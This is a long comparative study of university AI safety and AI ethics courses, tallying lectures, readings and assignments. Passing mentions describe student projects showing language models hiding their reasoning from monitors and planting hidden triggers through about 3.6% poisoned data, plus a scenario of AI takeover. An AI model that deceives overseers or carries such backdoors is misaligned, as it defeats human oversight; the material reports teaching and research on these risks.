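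Two more lectures covered present harms. One was on copyright, including *The New York Times*'s dispute with OpenAI. The other, in the second-last week, was on AI systems that fit Western values too closely and marginalise other people's. The course moved from this typical AI ethics problem to existential risk the following week, though the summaries do not connect the two.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which one of the centre's affiliates co-directs, lists both of Lamparth's courses for Stanford students. A student who took CS120 in autumn 2024 and the governance course the following winter would have had 29 classes, of which only the last was explicit.

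### Harvard's graduate course

Harvard's CS 2881R is a graduate computer science course that is also open to undergraduates. Its teacher, Boaz Barak, also works part-time on alignment at OpenAI. The course timetable lists 13 weekly classes of nearly three hours each (*CS 2881R*, 2025).

| Class | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Other |
| 2. Modern training of language models | Other |
| 3. Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks and security | Adjacent |
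| 4. Model specifications and compliance | Adjacent |
| 5. Content policies | Present-harm |
| 6. Recursive self-improvement | Adjacent |
| 7. Capabilities and safety | Adjacent |
| 8. Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Adjacent |
| 9. Economic impacts | Present-harm |
| 10. Interpretability | Adjacent |
| 11. Emotional reliance and persuasion | Present-harm |
| 12. Military and surveillance uses | Present-harm |
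| 13. Possible futures, with student presentations | Other |

Again, no class is labelled explicit. Six classes (46%) are adjacent and four (31%) are about present harms, a much larger share than in CS120. Some labels are debatable. The second class has a purely technical title, but three of its five assigned papers are about making language models behave as their developers intend. The twelfth covers mass surveillance, clearly a present harm, but also autonomous weapons and the risk that AI escalates a war.

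Catastrophic risk mattered more to the course than its timetable suggests. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which he wrote for prospective students, opens with a chart of possible futures arranged by economic growth and life expectancy. An OpenAI model estimated the numbers, which Barak warned were only illustrative. The futures range from one in which AI ends most diseases to a takeover that kills up to seven billion people. Others include mass unemployment, a rich elite that controls everybody else, and government by facial recognition, so the chart covers concerns from both AI ethics and catastrophic risk. Barak said the course would focus particularly on avoiding the chart's bottom-left corner, where incomes and lifespans both collapse.

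Barak also listed 19 questions the class might discuss. Two were explicitly about catastrophic risk, namely which AI abilities could lead to it and how to find "leading indicators" before a disaster happens. A leading indicator might be a model's score on a virology test. Other questions were about surveillance, warfare and removing private information from a trained model. Barak told students that the course would probably not reach many of the 19.

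Barak's *Learnings from AI safety course so far* describes a class, a few weeks into term, on model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Students wrote their own in groups, which took much longer than he had planned, so he said he would move the material on catastrophic risks and responsible scaling (tying the release of stronger models to stronger safeguards) to 16 October. The timetable calls that day's class "Capabilities vs. Safety". If that session counts as explicit coverage of catastrophic risk, the explicit share is 8% and minimum exposure is one session, because attendance was compulsory. Going by the timetable alone, both are zero.

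The class on recursive self-improvement also counts as adjacent to catastrophic risk, as Jack Clark's Oxford session on the same subject did, because faster progress in AI need not end in catastrophe. Students had to read Tom Davidson on how fast AI might take off, and a paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill on three kinds of "intelligence explosion". The optional readings included a case against the singularity. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self Improvement*, a student write-up of the class, describes the idea as central to current debates about takeoff.

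### Who teaches the ethics at Harvard?

Harvard's timetable lists ten guest lecturers. Four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, organisations that study how AI systems might deceive or evade their overseers.

Both present-harm classes with a named guest had a speaker from OpenAI. Ziad Reslan, who worked on its product policy, spoke about content rules, and Ronnie Chatterji, its chief economist, spoke about jobs and inequality. Both know a great deal about these subjects as insiders, but a sociologist of work might have started with people who lost their jobs, or asked whether a company should decide what its users may read. Students can therefore spend almost a third of a course on AI ethics topics without learning much about how AI ethics researchers approach them.

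Barak was open about this difficulty. His syllabus had a conflict-of-interest note, and he wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he was trying to find a range of speakers. But people at OpenAI were more likely to accept his invitations, and he had a better idea of which of them would suit a class.

Students mostly liked the course. In the official evaluation from Harvard (2025), 23 of the 35 who gave an overall rating chose "excellent". One critic wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and should have left much more time to question the guests. The same student thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion.

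A reader of *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, by head teaching assistant Rinberg, had a different worry about the link with OpenAI, fearing that such courses would neglect the dangers of recursive self-improvement and concentrate on immediate harms that could embarrass AI companies. The 2025 timetable doesn't support this, since Barak gave self-improvement a whole class. It is harder to know how critically the class discussed companies trying to achieve it.

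The course attracted students interested in AI ethics as well as those concerned with catastrophic risk. Jay, one of the students behind *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, helped to run Harvard's AI safety student group and hoped to learn about threats he might have overlooked. Another student told Harvard's evaluators about arriving with an interest in algorithmic bias, privacy and the environmental effects of AI, and said the course had helped to explain how technical research relates to those concerns. This is roughly the result a teacher covering both subjects would hope for, though only one student reported it.

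Barak called CS 2881R a "tasting menu" because topics such as regulation and jailbreaks could each fill a course. He worried that students learned less when a class became too philosophical and they had little to do themselves. Several students agreed that the course should be more technical, and one found the lectures on social effects especially speculative. If Barak follows this advice, he is more likely to cut back the classes closest to AI ethics than any others.

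Entry requirements also limit who is taught this mixture of topics. Harvard asked for experience with proofs, probability, machine learning and Python, and applicants had to reproduce a published experiment in which training a model on a narrow task made it misbehave more widely. Rinberg says 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. About half were undergraduates, and perhaps a fifth of the graduate students were doctoral students. Barak mentions law students among them, so the requirements did not exclude everyone outside science, but a humanities student who had never written code would have had little chance of getting in.

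The course is running again in autumn 2026. Barak (2026) lists the first six lectures, and none of their titles explicitly mentions catastrophe. The fourth, "Recursive Self-Improvement and AI Trajectories", is the most relevant to it. Its guests were the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has written at length about how AI companies could lose control of their systems. This year's named guests for the economics class were Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, who are academic economists and not from OpenAI.

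### Princeton's seminar

Princeton's computer science department offered a graduate seminar on the same subject, COS 598A, in spring 2025. Peter Henderson began most meetings with a short lecture or a guest speaker, and students then debated research papers. The *COS 598A* (2025) syllabus lists 12 meetings, including one for student presentations. None is explicit and eight (67%) are adjacent, the highest such share of the four courses.

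The adjacent meetings cover misuse, alignment, oversight, interpretability, monitoring, multi-agent systems and evaluation. The eighth is also classed as adjacent, but half of it dealt with the effects of deployed systems. Barak came to talk about models that reason over safety rules before they answer, and the class then turned to the social setting in which people use AI. The suggested readings for the second half included a study of software that helps child-protection staff decide which calls to investigate and a study of how language models might escalate a military crisis.

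AI ethics also comes up in the technical topics. For the meeting on scalable oversight, Henderson asked how to align models with human values when people can't do the task themselves, and then added "Whose values?" This let students discuss the engineering problem and the ethical one together. The readings included a proposal for models that reflect many sets of values and a project that collected feedback from people in different cultures.

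Two meetings count as present-harm meetings. The one on economic impacts clearly fits. The other covered concentrated power, liability and regulation, and most of its readings were about competition, employment and compensation for damage. One of its eight suggested readings is the only item in the syllabus with "catastrophic risk" in its title. In it, Gabriel Weil treats tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, as a tool for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The usual difficulty with this approach is that nobody can collect damages from a company after a disaster that destroys the courts or costs far more than the company owns.

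Princeton's reading lists, which include Weil, are suggestions. Students chose papers from them for debates and written responses, and could propose others. No reading was required, so a page share can't be calculated for each topic. A student interested in catastrophe could build much of her work around it, while a classmate chose papers on legal research tools and software for social workers.

### Does a combined centre make a difference?

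The table compares the four courses.

| Course | Sessions | Explicit | Adjacent | Present-harm | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 (autumn 2025) | 18 | 0 (0%) | 9 (50%) | 1 (6%) | 8 (44%) |
| Stanford STS 14 / CS 134 (winter 2025) | 10 | 1 (10%) | 6 (60%) | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) |
| Harvard CS 2881R (autumn 2025) | 13 | 0 (0%) | 6 (46%) | 4 (31%) | 3 (23%) |
| Princeton COS 598A (spring 2025) | 12 | 0 (0%) | 8 (67%) | 2 (17%) | 2 (17%) |

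CS120 has no more sessions explicitly on both agendas than the courses from ordinary departments, although one would expect more if a combined centre brought the two together in the classroom. It also has the smallest share of sessions on present harms. Even if its two doubtful classes were both about present harms, Harvard's share would still be almost twice as large. The governance course has more sessions on both agendas and a larger share on present harms, but its subject is a likelier explanation than the centre, since arguments about regulation soon lead to arguments about what the rules should prevent.

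The centre's influence is clearer in the engineering classes. CS120 had a class on validation, taught by Sydney Katz, and another partly on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system will behave as specified. Students could go on to take Katz's full course. Even here, the courses differ only in degree, because the Princeton syllabus includes a meeting on monitoring and control and suggests papers by Katz and her Stanford colleague Mykel Kochenderfer.

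Technical courses at different universities may resemble one another because they draw on the same small group of people. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, was a guest in CS120, CS 2881R and COS 598A in 2025. Teachers who invite the same speakers and assign the same well-known papers will end up with similar syllabuses, whether or not ethicists work nearby.

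## A Stanford governance course that assigns both literatures

In autumn 2025, students in Stanford's Governing Artificial Intelligence course spent more time on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk than those in CS120. Nate Persily, a law professor, taught it with Rob Reich, a political philosopher, and two computer scientists, Sanmi Koyejo and Anka Reuel. Reich had spent the previous academic year advising the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. Stanford lists the course under eight course numbers in law, computer science, communication, political science, international policy and global studies. It has no prerequisites, and both undergraduates and graduate students can take it.

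*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) summarises each of the 20 lectures and lists the readings, with page counts for most of them. That is enough to calculate the session share, the page share and the minimum exposure.

### The 20 lectures

The page counts below leave out supplementary readings and anything without a stated length.

| Lecture | Label | Pages |
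|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction and competing visions of AI | Explicit | 132 |
| 2. History of governing frontier technologies | Other | 51 |
| 3. Technical foundations | Other | 93 |
| 4. Bias, discrimination and fairness | Present-harm | 218 |
| 5. Democracy and disinformation | Present-harm | 28 |
| 6. Privacy | Present-harm | 129 |
| 7. European Union law and policy | Adjacent | 107 |
| 8. American law and policy | Adjacent | 96 |
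| 9. Governance in the rest of the world | Other | Not stated |
| 10. Work, competition and antitrust | Present-harm | 271 |
| 11. Hardware, infrastructure and energy | Adjacent | 67 |
| 12. National security and international governance | Adjacent | 238 |
| 13. Governance inside companies | Adjacent | 236 |
| 14. Evaluation of AI systems | Adjacent | 68 |
| 15. Data, transparency and access | Adjacent | 158 |
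| 16. Copyright and free speech | Present-harm | 222 |
| 17. AI agents | Adjacent | 179 |
| 18. Being human in an age of AI | Other | 121 |
| 19. Antitrust and defamation | Present-harm | None new |
| 20. Ethics, existential risks and the future of governance | Explicit | 174 |

Two of the 20 lectures are explicit (10%), eight are adjacent (40%), six are about present harms (30%) and four are about other subjects (20%). The first lecture counts as explicit because its summary mentions artificial superintelligence and "arguments for managing extreme risks", and the last because its title includes "Existential Risks". The explicit share is the same as in the governance course that Reuel taught with Lamparth the previous winter, and the share on present harms is almost as large as Harvard's.

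Lectures 11 and 15 could have a different label. Half of lecture 11 covers data centres' energy use and the environmental damage it causes, and the other half covers controlling access to the computing power needed for frontier AI. Lecture 15 covers creators' rights and whether companies should release their models for anyone to download. Counting both as present-harm lectures would raise that category's share to 40% and lower the adjacent share to 30%, but there would still be only two explicit lectures.

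### Two views of the near future

Students had to read 132 pages for the first lecture: "AI 2027" (71 pages), "AI as Normal Technology" (41 pages) and Helen Toner's "Unresolved Debates about the Future of AI" (20 pages).

"AI 2027" is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which a fictional American company builds AI agents that help with its own research. Each generation speeds up work on the next. By late 2027 the agents are far better at research than any human, and the company finds signs that they have goals of their own. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and switches to models that people can monitor more easily. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

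Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product with it, and getting people to adopt the product. Invention can be quick and adoption very slow. A program that reads X-rays better than a radiologist still has to pass clinical trials, and hospitals have to train staff and decide who is liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control throughout. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes AI as "transformative but normal" and "not superintelligence".

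The main disagreement is whether the obstacles that slow AI down in a hospital would also slow it down inside an AI company. Most of the acceleration in "AI 2027" happens on the company's own servers, where there are no patients to protect and no regulator has to approve each step. If AI can do most AI research, slow adoption elsewhere may not delay superintelligence by much. A sceptic would reply that research has its own bottlenecks, such as the supply of chips and experiments that take weeks to run. Toner's essay helps here because she leaves open how much AI can improve AI.

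The two texts also support different policies. Someone who found "AI 2027" convincing would probably want governments to watch the leading companies closely and be ready to slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for example with better defences against cyberattacks, and they worry that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power. Students who have thought about this disagreement should get more out of the later lectures on law, because the view they hold can determine whether a rule seems excessive or far too weak.

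Neither text starts with the people whom AI already harms. *The Political Economy of AI*, a syllabus by the political scientist Henry Farrell on Programmable Mutter, begins with the same three readings but adds an article he co-wrote on large AI models as "cultural and social technologies". The article, which has no equivalent on the Stanford list for the first day, gives students a way to think about AI that doesn't focus mainly on how soon it will become superhuman.

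Such a pairing may not divide a class evenly. *Class 4*, by Hossain, Chen and colleagues, describes another university class on the same two texts, where students generally found "AI as Normal Technology" more realistic. Stanford's students may have reacted differently.

### What students read about fairness

Lecture 4 has six readings totalling 218 pages, 65% more than the first lecture. The longest is Aziz Huq's 92-page article on racial equity in algorithmic criminal justice. Next are three chapters of a fairness textbook, at 71 pages the same length as "AI 2027". Narayanan also co-wrote the textbook, so students read him both as an expert on present harms and as a critic of predictions about superintelligence, though the lecture summaries don't connect the two.

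Students learn several technical definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a program to select the same proportion of each group. Equalized odds requires it to have the same rate of correct detections and the same rate of false alarms in each group. These definitions can conflict with other reasonable requirements.

Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend among 200 defendants, 100 from each of two groups.

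| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, the program is right about 80% of the people it flags and catches 80% of those who reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in Group A who would not have reoffended (20%), compared with 4 of 80 in Group B (5%), so it doesn't meet equalized odds. It also doesn't meet demographic parity, because it flags half of Group A and a fifth of Group B. In one of the assigned papers, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues prove that risk scores can't avoid conflicts of this kind unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

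No lecture explains loss of control in comparable technical detail. Students learn how developers train models with human or AI feedback, and later read two papers on how a model's safety training can fail. But none of the 20 summaries includes the problem of a system that learns the wrong goal, which took up the first day of Barez's course at Oxford. A student could finish this course able to calculate whether a bail score meets equalized odds, but with only a general idea of why an AI system might resist shutdown.

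### Counting the pages

The stated lengths add up to 2,588 pages, or about 259 for each of the ten weeks. Four readings are clearly about catastrophic risk or the case against it: "AI 2027", "AI as Normal Technology", and two from the last lecture, a review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar and "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Together they come to 159 pages:

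page share = (71 + 41 + 13 + 34) ÷ 2,588 = 6.1%

The 218 pages for the fairness lecture alone make up 8.4%, and the present-harm lectures together account for 34%.

A looser definition would raise the figure for catastrophic risk, because some readings for the adjacent lectures deal with catastrophe even though the lecture summaries don't mention it. Students in lecture 8 read California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models that the governor had signed about two weeks earlier. In lecture 13 they read Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and an article on whether such policies work. Lecture 7 includes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers loss of control among other large-scale risks. Counting these four readings in full, along with Toner's essay and a chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises the page share to 11%. That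 is probably too high, since much of the European code is about copyright, transparency and paperwork.

Seventeen items have no stated length, including a video and all five readings for lecture 9. None is obviously about catastrophic risk, so including them would lower the share a little. But Persily and colleagues let students skim one 63-page reading and read only the executive summary of a 101-page United Nations report. Leaving out both would raise the share only from 6.1% to 6.6%.

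Page counts also measure effort unevenly, because a page from a law journal may be half footnotes while a page from a computer science conference may hold two dense columns of mathematics. Probably few students finished everything. They had 218 pages to read for a Wednesday class on fairness, two days after a class that assigned 93. The 132 pages for the first lecture were due on the first day of term, when some students may still have been choosing their courses.

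### Existential risk in the last lecture

The last lecture has 16 readings, far more than a 90-minute class could discuss. The four most relevant to catastrophe take different approaches.

Hadshar reviews the evidence that AI systems might seek power against human wishes and cause an existential catastrophe. She finds good evidence that systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them, but relies much more on theoretical arguments for the claim that they would seek power. She concludes that nobody can be very confident either that the risk is large or that it doesn't exist. The review suits a mixed class because it separates the steps of the argument, so a student can accept one and reject the next. But it dates from 2023, before most of the laboratory tests of deception in language models, and by December 2025 it needed to be taught alongside a newer reading.

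Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more concerned with relations between states. They argue that if one country came close to controlling a superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept permanent defeat, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. Deterrence depends on rivals being able to see how far a project has progressed and to stop it without starting a war.

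Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter is older and broader. It begins with a bank whose program may be rejecting mortgage applicants because of their race, then moves on to the moral status of machines and to superintelligence. It is one of the few readings on the list that deal with both a typical present harm and the long-term danger, and it is only 18 pages long.

Stephen Casper and colleagues warn that governments can wait too long if they demand strong evidence before regulating AI. In a five-page reading on the same list, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for basing AI policy on scientific evidence. This disagreement matters to both AI ethics and catastrophic risk, because it applies as much to a hiring program that may discriminate as to a model that may help someone build a weapon.

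Other readings for that day have little to do with catastrophe, including Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", an essay on whether artefacts have politics, and two studies of whose opinions language models reflect. Persily and colleagues say the list combines readings "from two previous sessions". The first nine items are mostly about ethics and norms and the other seven mostly about advanced AI and its risks, so the teachers had probably planned a lecture on each subject.

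The lecture on antitrust and defamation may explain the change. Apart from one newspaper article, all its readings come from lectures 10 and 16, which suggests that the class had run out of time for those subjects. The article is from 12 November, so the teachers must have revised the plan late in the term. If they did merge two lectures to make room, existential risk went from taking up most of a class to sharing one with ethics, norms, scientific breakthroughs and the future of regulation. The title still included it, but it may have had only half an hour.

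### The exemption for law students

Attendance was compulsory for students from outside the law school, so they heard at least two lectures explicitly about catastrophic risk and all six on present harms. No graduate course with a published programme at Cambridge, Oxford, Harvard or Princeton clearly required this much of both.

Persily and colleagues did not expect law students to attend the last two classes, which overlapped with the law school's reading period. These students could therefore miss the lecture on existential risk, leaving them with one lecture in 18 (6%) explicitly about catastrophic risk and five about present harms. They would also miss the lecture on antitrust and defamation, two of the most legal subjects in the course, though they should already have done most of the reading for it.

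Law students' minimum exposure was arguably zero. A law student could miss up to two lectures, including the first, and remain eligible for the top grade. She would still spend many hours on frontier AI policy, but no class she had to attend would explicitly cover catastrophe. This is a good reason to calculate minimum exposure separately for each group of students in a course that several departments share. A single figure of two would be wrong for the law students, some of whom will presumably write or interpret the rules for AI.

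The exemption seems to be an unintended result of the lecture schedule. Moving existential risk to any of the first 18 lectures would have removed most of the difference between the groups.

### Does the course begin and end with catastrophe, or leave it at the edges?

The lectures explicitly on this subject were on 22 September and 3 December, more than ten weeks apart. One good reason to put the subject first is that students could then consider every later topic in light of the dispute between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology". In lecture 14, for example, they learn that a test may not measure what its designers think it does. Such a flaw is a nuisance if AI is a normal technology, but could be disastrous if a company relies on the test to decide whether its model is safe to release.

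The course also returns to this dispute at the end, in lecture 20. According to the lecture's summary, one of its main subjects is the idea of AI as a "normal" technology, in contrast to views of AI as fundamentally transformative or dangerous. By then students have spent a term studying the laws, companies and technical tests that would have to deal with either future, so they should be able to argue about the dispute much better than on the first day.

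In practice, both places are weak. All four teachers also used the first lecture to introduce themselves and their disciplines, and anyone who joined late would have missed it. The last lecture was overcrowded, and by then non-law students had already handed in two of their three assignments. In the earlier Stanford course that Reuel taught with Lamparth, the future of AI was also left until the last week.

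The 18 lectures in between matter most. If the teachers kept referring to the opening debate in them, catastrophic risk framed the whole course for students who attended the beginning and end, but the summaries give only modest support for this. Eight of the lectures are on closely related subjects, yet no summary refers back to the first lecture's readings. Students could follow the lectures on export controls and company audits without remembering "AI 2027".

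### Earlier editions and autumn 2026

Stanford Law School lists the course again for autumn 2026 with the same four teachers. No syllabus for that edition seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the course still includes two lectures on existential risk, or whether law students can still miss the second.

The course changed between spring and autumn 2025. Persily taught the spring edition with Florence G'sell and Elizabeth Kelly, who both returned as guest speakers that autumn. According to Stanford Law School's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, the spring course was worth two units and cross-listed only with international policy. The autumn course was worth three units, was cross-listed with several more departments and included technical assignments. The spring description covered regulation, privacy, civil rights and national security, among other subjects, but did not mention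 artificial general intelligence. The autumn description said that some experts expected such AI within the coming decade.

Neither description mentions catastrophic or existential risk, so students would have to open the syllabus to find out that the course covered it. In May 2026, the computer science catalogue entry for Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* still carried the older description, which gave students even less information.

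The scenario in "AI 2027" begins in mid-2025. If it is on this autumn's reading list, students can compare more than a year of its predictions with what happened, which the 2025 class could not do.

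## What students are assessed on and what they do next

A graduate student can attend classes on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk but do all her graded work on one of them. She will probably learn the subject she spends months writing about much better than one she hears about in a single class. On CFI's MPhil, for example, students need only 36 hours of taught seminars but write up to 24,000 words. None of the courses below clearly requires students to use both literatures in the same assignment, although several allow it.

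### Essays and dissertations at Cambridge

Students on the MPhil at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence write a 4,000-word essay in the first term, an 8,000-word essay in the second and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words in the third. The dissertation counts for half of the final mark, according to the University of Cambridge. The centre doesn't tie this work to particular modules and asks for original arguments or evidence instead of literature reviews.

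A student could spend three weeks playing Intelligence Rising and write only about biased decisions. She could also do the reverse, if she can find a suitable supervisor. Each student gets ten hours of supervision, and dissertation supervisors come from CFI.

Earlier students wrote one more essay. An older page from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists three essays before the dissertation, of up to 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 words. Under the new rules, students have more space to develop an argument but one fewer chance to try a topic from the other agenda, whether that is AI ethics or catastrophic risk.

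Students on CFI's MPhil also hear about one another's topics in about 24 hours of student-led seminars on work in progress, two-thirds as many hours as the minimum taught programme. A student writing about bail scores could learn a fair amount about loss of control over AI this way, but in some years nobody may choose that subject.

CSER's MPhil connects the essays more closely to the teaching. Students write two essays of up to 5,000 words on the core or elective modules, each worth 20% of the mark, according to the University of Cambridge. The dissertation is worth 50%, and a presentation and a 2,500-word essay on futures methods are worth 5% each. The published rules don't require any of this work to be about AI, so a student could write her essays on pandemics and her dissertation on volcanoes, and graduate without having written about AI ethics or catastrophic AI risk.

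Students on the part-time MSt complete an assignment for every module. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*, a 2,000-word assignment for Module 1 counts for 8% of the mark, and three 4,500-word assignments count for 14% each. A 15,000-word dissertation counts for the other 50%, and students need an average of at least 60 in the assignments before they can start it.

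Only Module 2's outline includes the relationship between AI's near- and long-term challenges. If the assignment had to address that relationship, every student would probably need to read some of the literature on both for 14% of the mark. But the outline also lists privacy, fairness and accountability, so students may be able to write about one of those instead.

### Assignments in the shorter courses

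Stanford's governance course has the most varied assignments. Persily and colleagues asked most students to write a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words, a policy memo in a group of up to three, and a plan for testing an AI model. Each was worth 30% of the grade, and attendance made up the other 10%.

For the testing plan, students picked something to measure in a model, such as deception, persuasion or fairness. They identified a risk that mattered for policy, criticised the existing tests and designed a better one, including the data, the scoring and how regulators could use it. Persuasion would have suited a student who wanted to combine AI ethics and catastrophic risk. She could have tested whether a chatbot can make voters believe a false claim, which is a present harm, and whether it can persuade a supervisor to lift its restrictions, which matters for loss of control. But a student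 could also have written about fairness in three assignments that together made up 90% of the grade.

Because of when assignments were due, students were better prepared to work on present harms than on catastrophic risk. The philosophy paper was due on 17 October, after eight lectures, including three on present harms and only one explicitly on catastrophe. The lecture on existential risk came two days before the testing plan was due, too late to be much use. Law students had to join a policy memo group, but their grade came from a research paper of at least 25 pages on any topic within the course.

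In CS120, the final project counts for a third of the grade and two peer reviews for a twelfth, according to Stanford. For the project, students can run an experiment, review the literature or write policy recommendations, and they have to cite work from outside the reading list. They also take weekly quizzes on the lectures and required readings. A teacher who assigned readings on both AI ethics and catastrophic risk could use quizzes to check that every student had read both. CS120's quizzes would mostly have tested technical subjects.

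Oxford's alignment course has a much narrower assignment. Barez asked the AIMS doctoral students for 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail, due the Monday after the course ended. A student could bring in AI ethics by writing about a hiring program that copies a firm's past prejudices because its designers gave it the wrong objective. But a student could also complete the assignment without discussing fairness, for example by writing about a model that hides its goals.

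In Henderson's course at Princeton, debates about research papers counted for 35% of the grade, participation for 15% and a team project for 50%. In each debate, one student presented a paper, two defended it and two criticised it, much as reviewers for a conference would. Each student took part in two debates, and students chose the papers themselves. This format could work very well in a combined course if the teacher assigned the papers instead, because a student worried about superintelligence might then have to defend a study of child-protection software.

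Students in Harvard's AI safety course had to reproduce one of five AI safety papers with a small twist, then write a final paper of five to ten pages and present a poster. Small groups also ran experiments for the weekly classes. For the class on scheming, Harvard suggested giving models impossible tasks or conflicting objectives to show how these lead to lying. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, these experiments took a lot of work but were optional and earned no credit.

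The table covers only essays, reports and projects.

| Course | Longest piece of work | Must students write about present harms? | Must they write about catastrophic AI risk or an adjacent subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, CFI's MPhil | Dissertation, 12,000 words | No | No |
| Cambridge, CSER's MPhil | Dissertation, 12,000 words | No | No |
| Cambridge, CFI's MSt | Dissertation, 15,000 words | Almost certainly | No |
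| Oxford, alignment course | Report, 1,500 words | No | Yes |
| Stanford, governance (most students) | Testing plan, 8–15 pages | No | No |
| Stanford, governance (law students) | Research paper, at least 25 pages | No | No |
| Stanford, CS120 | Final project | No | No |
| Princeton, COS 598A | Project paper | No | No |
| Harvard, CS 2881R | Project paper, 5–10 pages | No | Very probably |

### What students chose to write about

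Cambridge dissertations would best show what students do with so much freedom, but neither the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) nor the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) seems to publish a list of titles. CFI has published the research interests of its 2024 cohort at their induction day. One student planned to study how people in the Global South imagine AI, which is closer to AI ethics than to catastrophic risk. The final dissertations may be very different from these early interests.

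Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists 19 projects with short abstracts. None of the abstracts names a catastrophic outcome, so no project counts as explicitly about catastrophic risk. Eleven (58%) are on topics adjacent to it, three (16%) are about present harms and five (26%) are about other subjects.

One related project had models play Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their roles. The students concluded that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable way to monitor it, because a model can hide what it is doing when it has a reason to compete. Another team trained 175 copies of a small model on data with different amounts of poison to find out how much it takes to plant a hidden trigger. Poisoning about 3.6% of the data was enough for the trigger to work half the time.

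The three projects on present harms dealt with misinformation, legal advice and delusions. In the legal project, students asked five models to draft court complaints for people without lawyers and found that between 5% and more than 30% of the case law was invented. The delusions team tested ways to stop chatbots from confirming users' false beliefs, and the best one cut such confirmations by 47%. These results come from class projects that took about a month, so they need checking before anyone relies on them.

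No team wrote mainly about biased decisions, privacy or surveillance. The share of projects on present harms was about half the share of classes on them, partly because students began their final projects in early November, before the classes on emotional reliance and on surveillance.

The teaching staff may also have influenced students' choice of topics. Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, suggested a long list, and about five projects came from it. He writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that most groups met with him because he was the most "AI safety pilled" of the staff. If one of the other assistants had studied algorithmic bias, a few more groups might have written about it.

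### Whether the teaching changed anyone's mind

Harvard's *2025 Fall Individual Report FAS-COMPSCI 2881R-Topics in Foundations of ML* (2025), the official course evaluation, includes a question about whether the course affected students' plans for study or work. Of the 32 students who answered, 18 (56%) chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", and one chose "not at all". The class had 65 students, so if the course had no comparable effect on those who didn't answer, the share of the whole class would be 28%.

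Students' views moved in different directions. One now thought AI safety was the world's most important problem. Another took misalignment somewhat more seriously but still expected the harm to come mostly from job losses, scams and cyberattacks. A third became less afraid of rapid AI progress, and a fourth said the course had confirmed their belief that AI would not take over soon. A survey that reported only the average change in concern could miss most of these differences, because increases and decreases would cancel out.

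Harvard also asked students which questions in AI safety they found most important. They mentioned overseeing more capable models and understanding how models work, but also misinformation, economic effects, emotional dependence on chatbots and the concentration of power. These answers suggest that the technical students cared about both agendas, but they are weak evidence that the course taught them to, because nobody had asked the same question at the start of term.

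Some students had strong interests before the course. After Chooi, Siwek and Wang wrote up the first class, Chooi and Wang joined a project on how one model can pick up another's hidden traits from data that looks unrelated. Chooi was already active in Harvard's AI safety student group and might well have worked on something similar without the course.

Rinberg's team sent a second questionnaire, which 21 of 69 students answered. Many said they now had a clearer idea of what "safety" means and could better separate speculative worries from concrete technical problems. For some, the course confirmed an interest they already had. Rinberg used ChatGPT to summarise the answers and edited the summary very little, so it may understate disagreements. Some students probably answered both surveys, so the second is not fully independent of the first.

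A better study would test students' knowledge and ask about their views before and after the course, and do the same with similar students who didn't take it. The roughly 200 people who filled in Harvard's interest form but didn't take the class were a possible comparison group. But they would have differed from the students who took it, since the staff selected people partly for their work on a programming exercise. Choosing students at random from applicants of similar ability would make the comparison much fairer.

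At Princeton, the audience scored each paper from 1 to 10 before and after the debate, and the teachers shared both results with the class. The scores measure whether students would accept a paper, not how worried they are about its subject. But a teacher could easily use the same method to find out whether a debate on existential risk or biased decisions changes what students think.

### Where graduates go

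Jai Patel, the best-known example from CFI's MPhil, got a full-time job at the British government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In a comment dated May 2024 on the University of Cambridge site, he credited the network he had joined and the "signal" of having a Cambridge master's. He also had offers of research fellowships in AI and in global priorities.

The university chose Patel's testimonial, so it shows what a graduate can achieve but not what is typical. He also wrote it before the course had ended. A network and a well-known name could have helped him whatever the modules covered, so his success is better evidence of the degree's reputation than of its syllabus.

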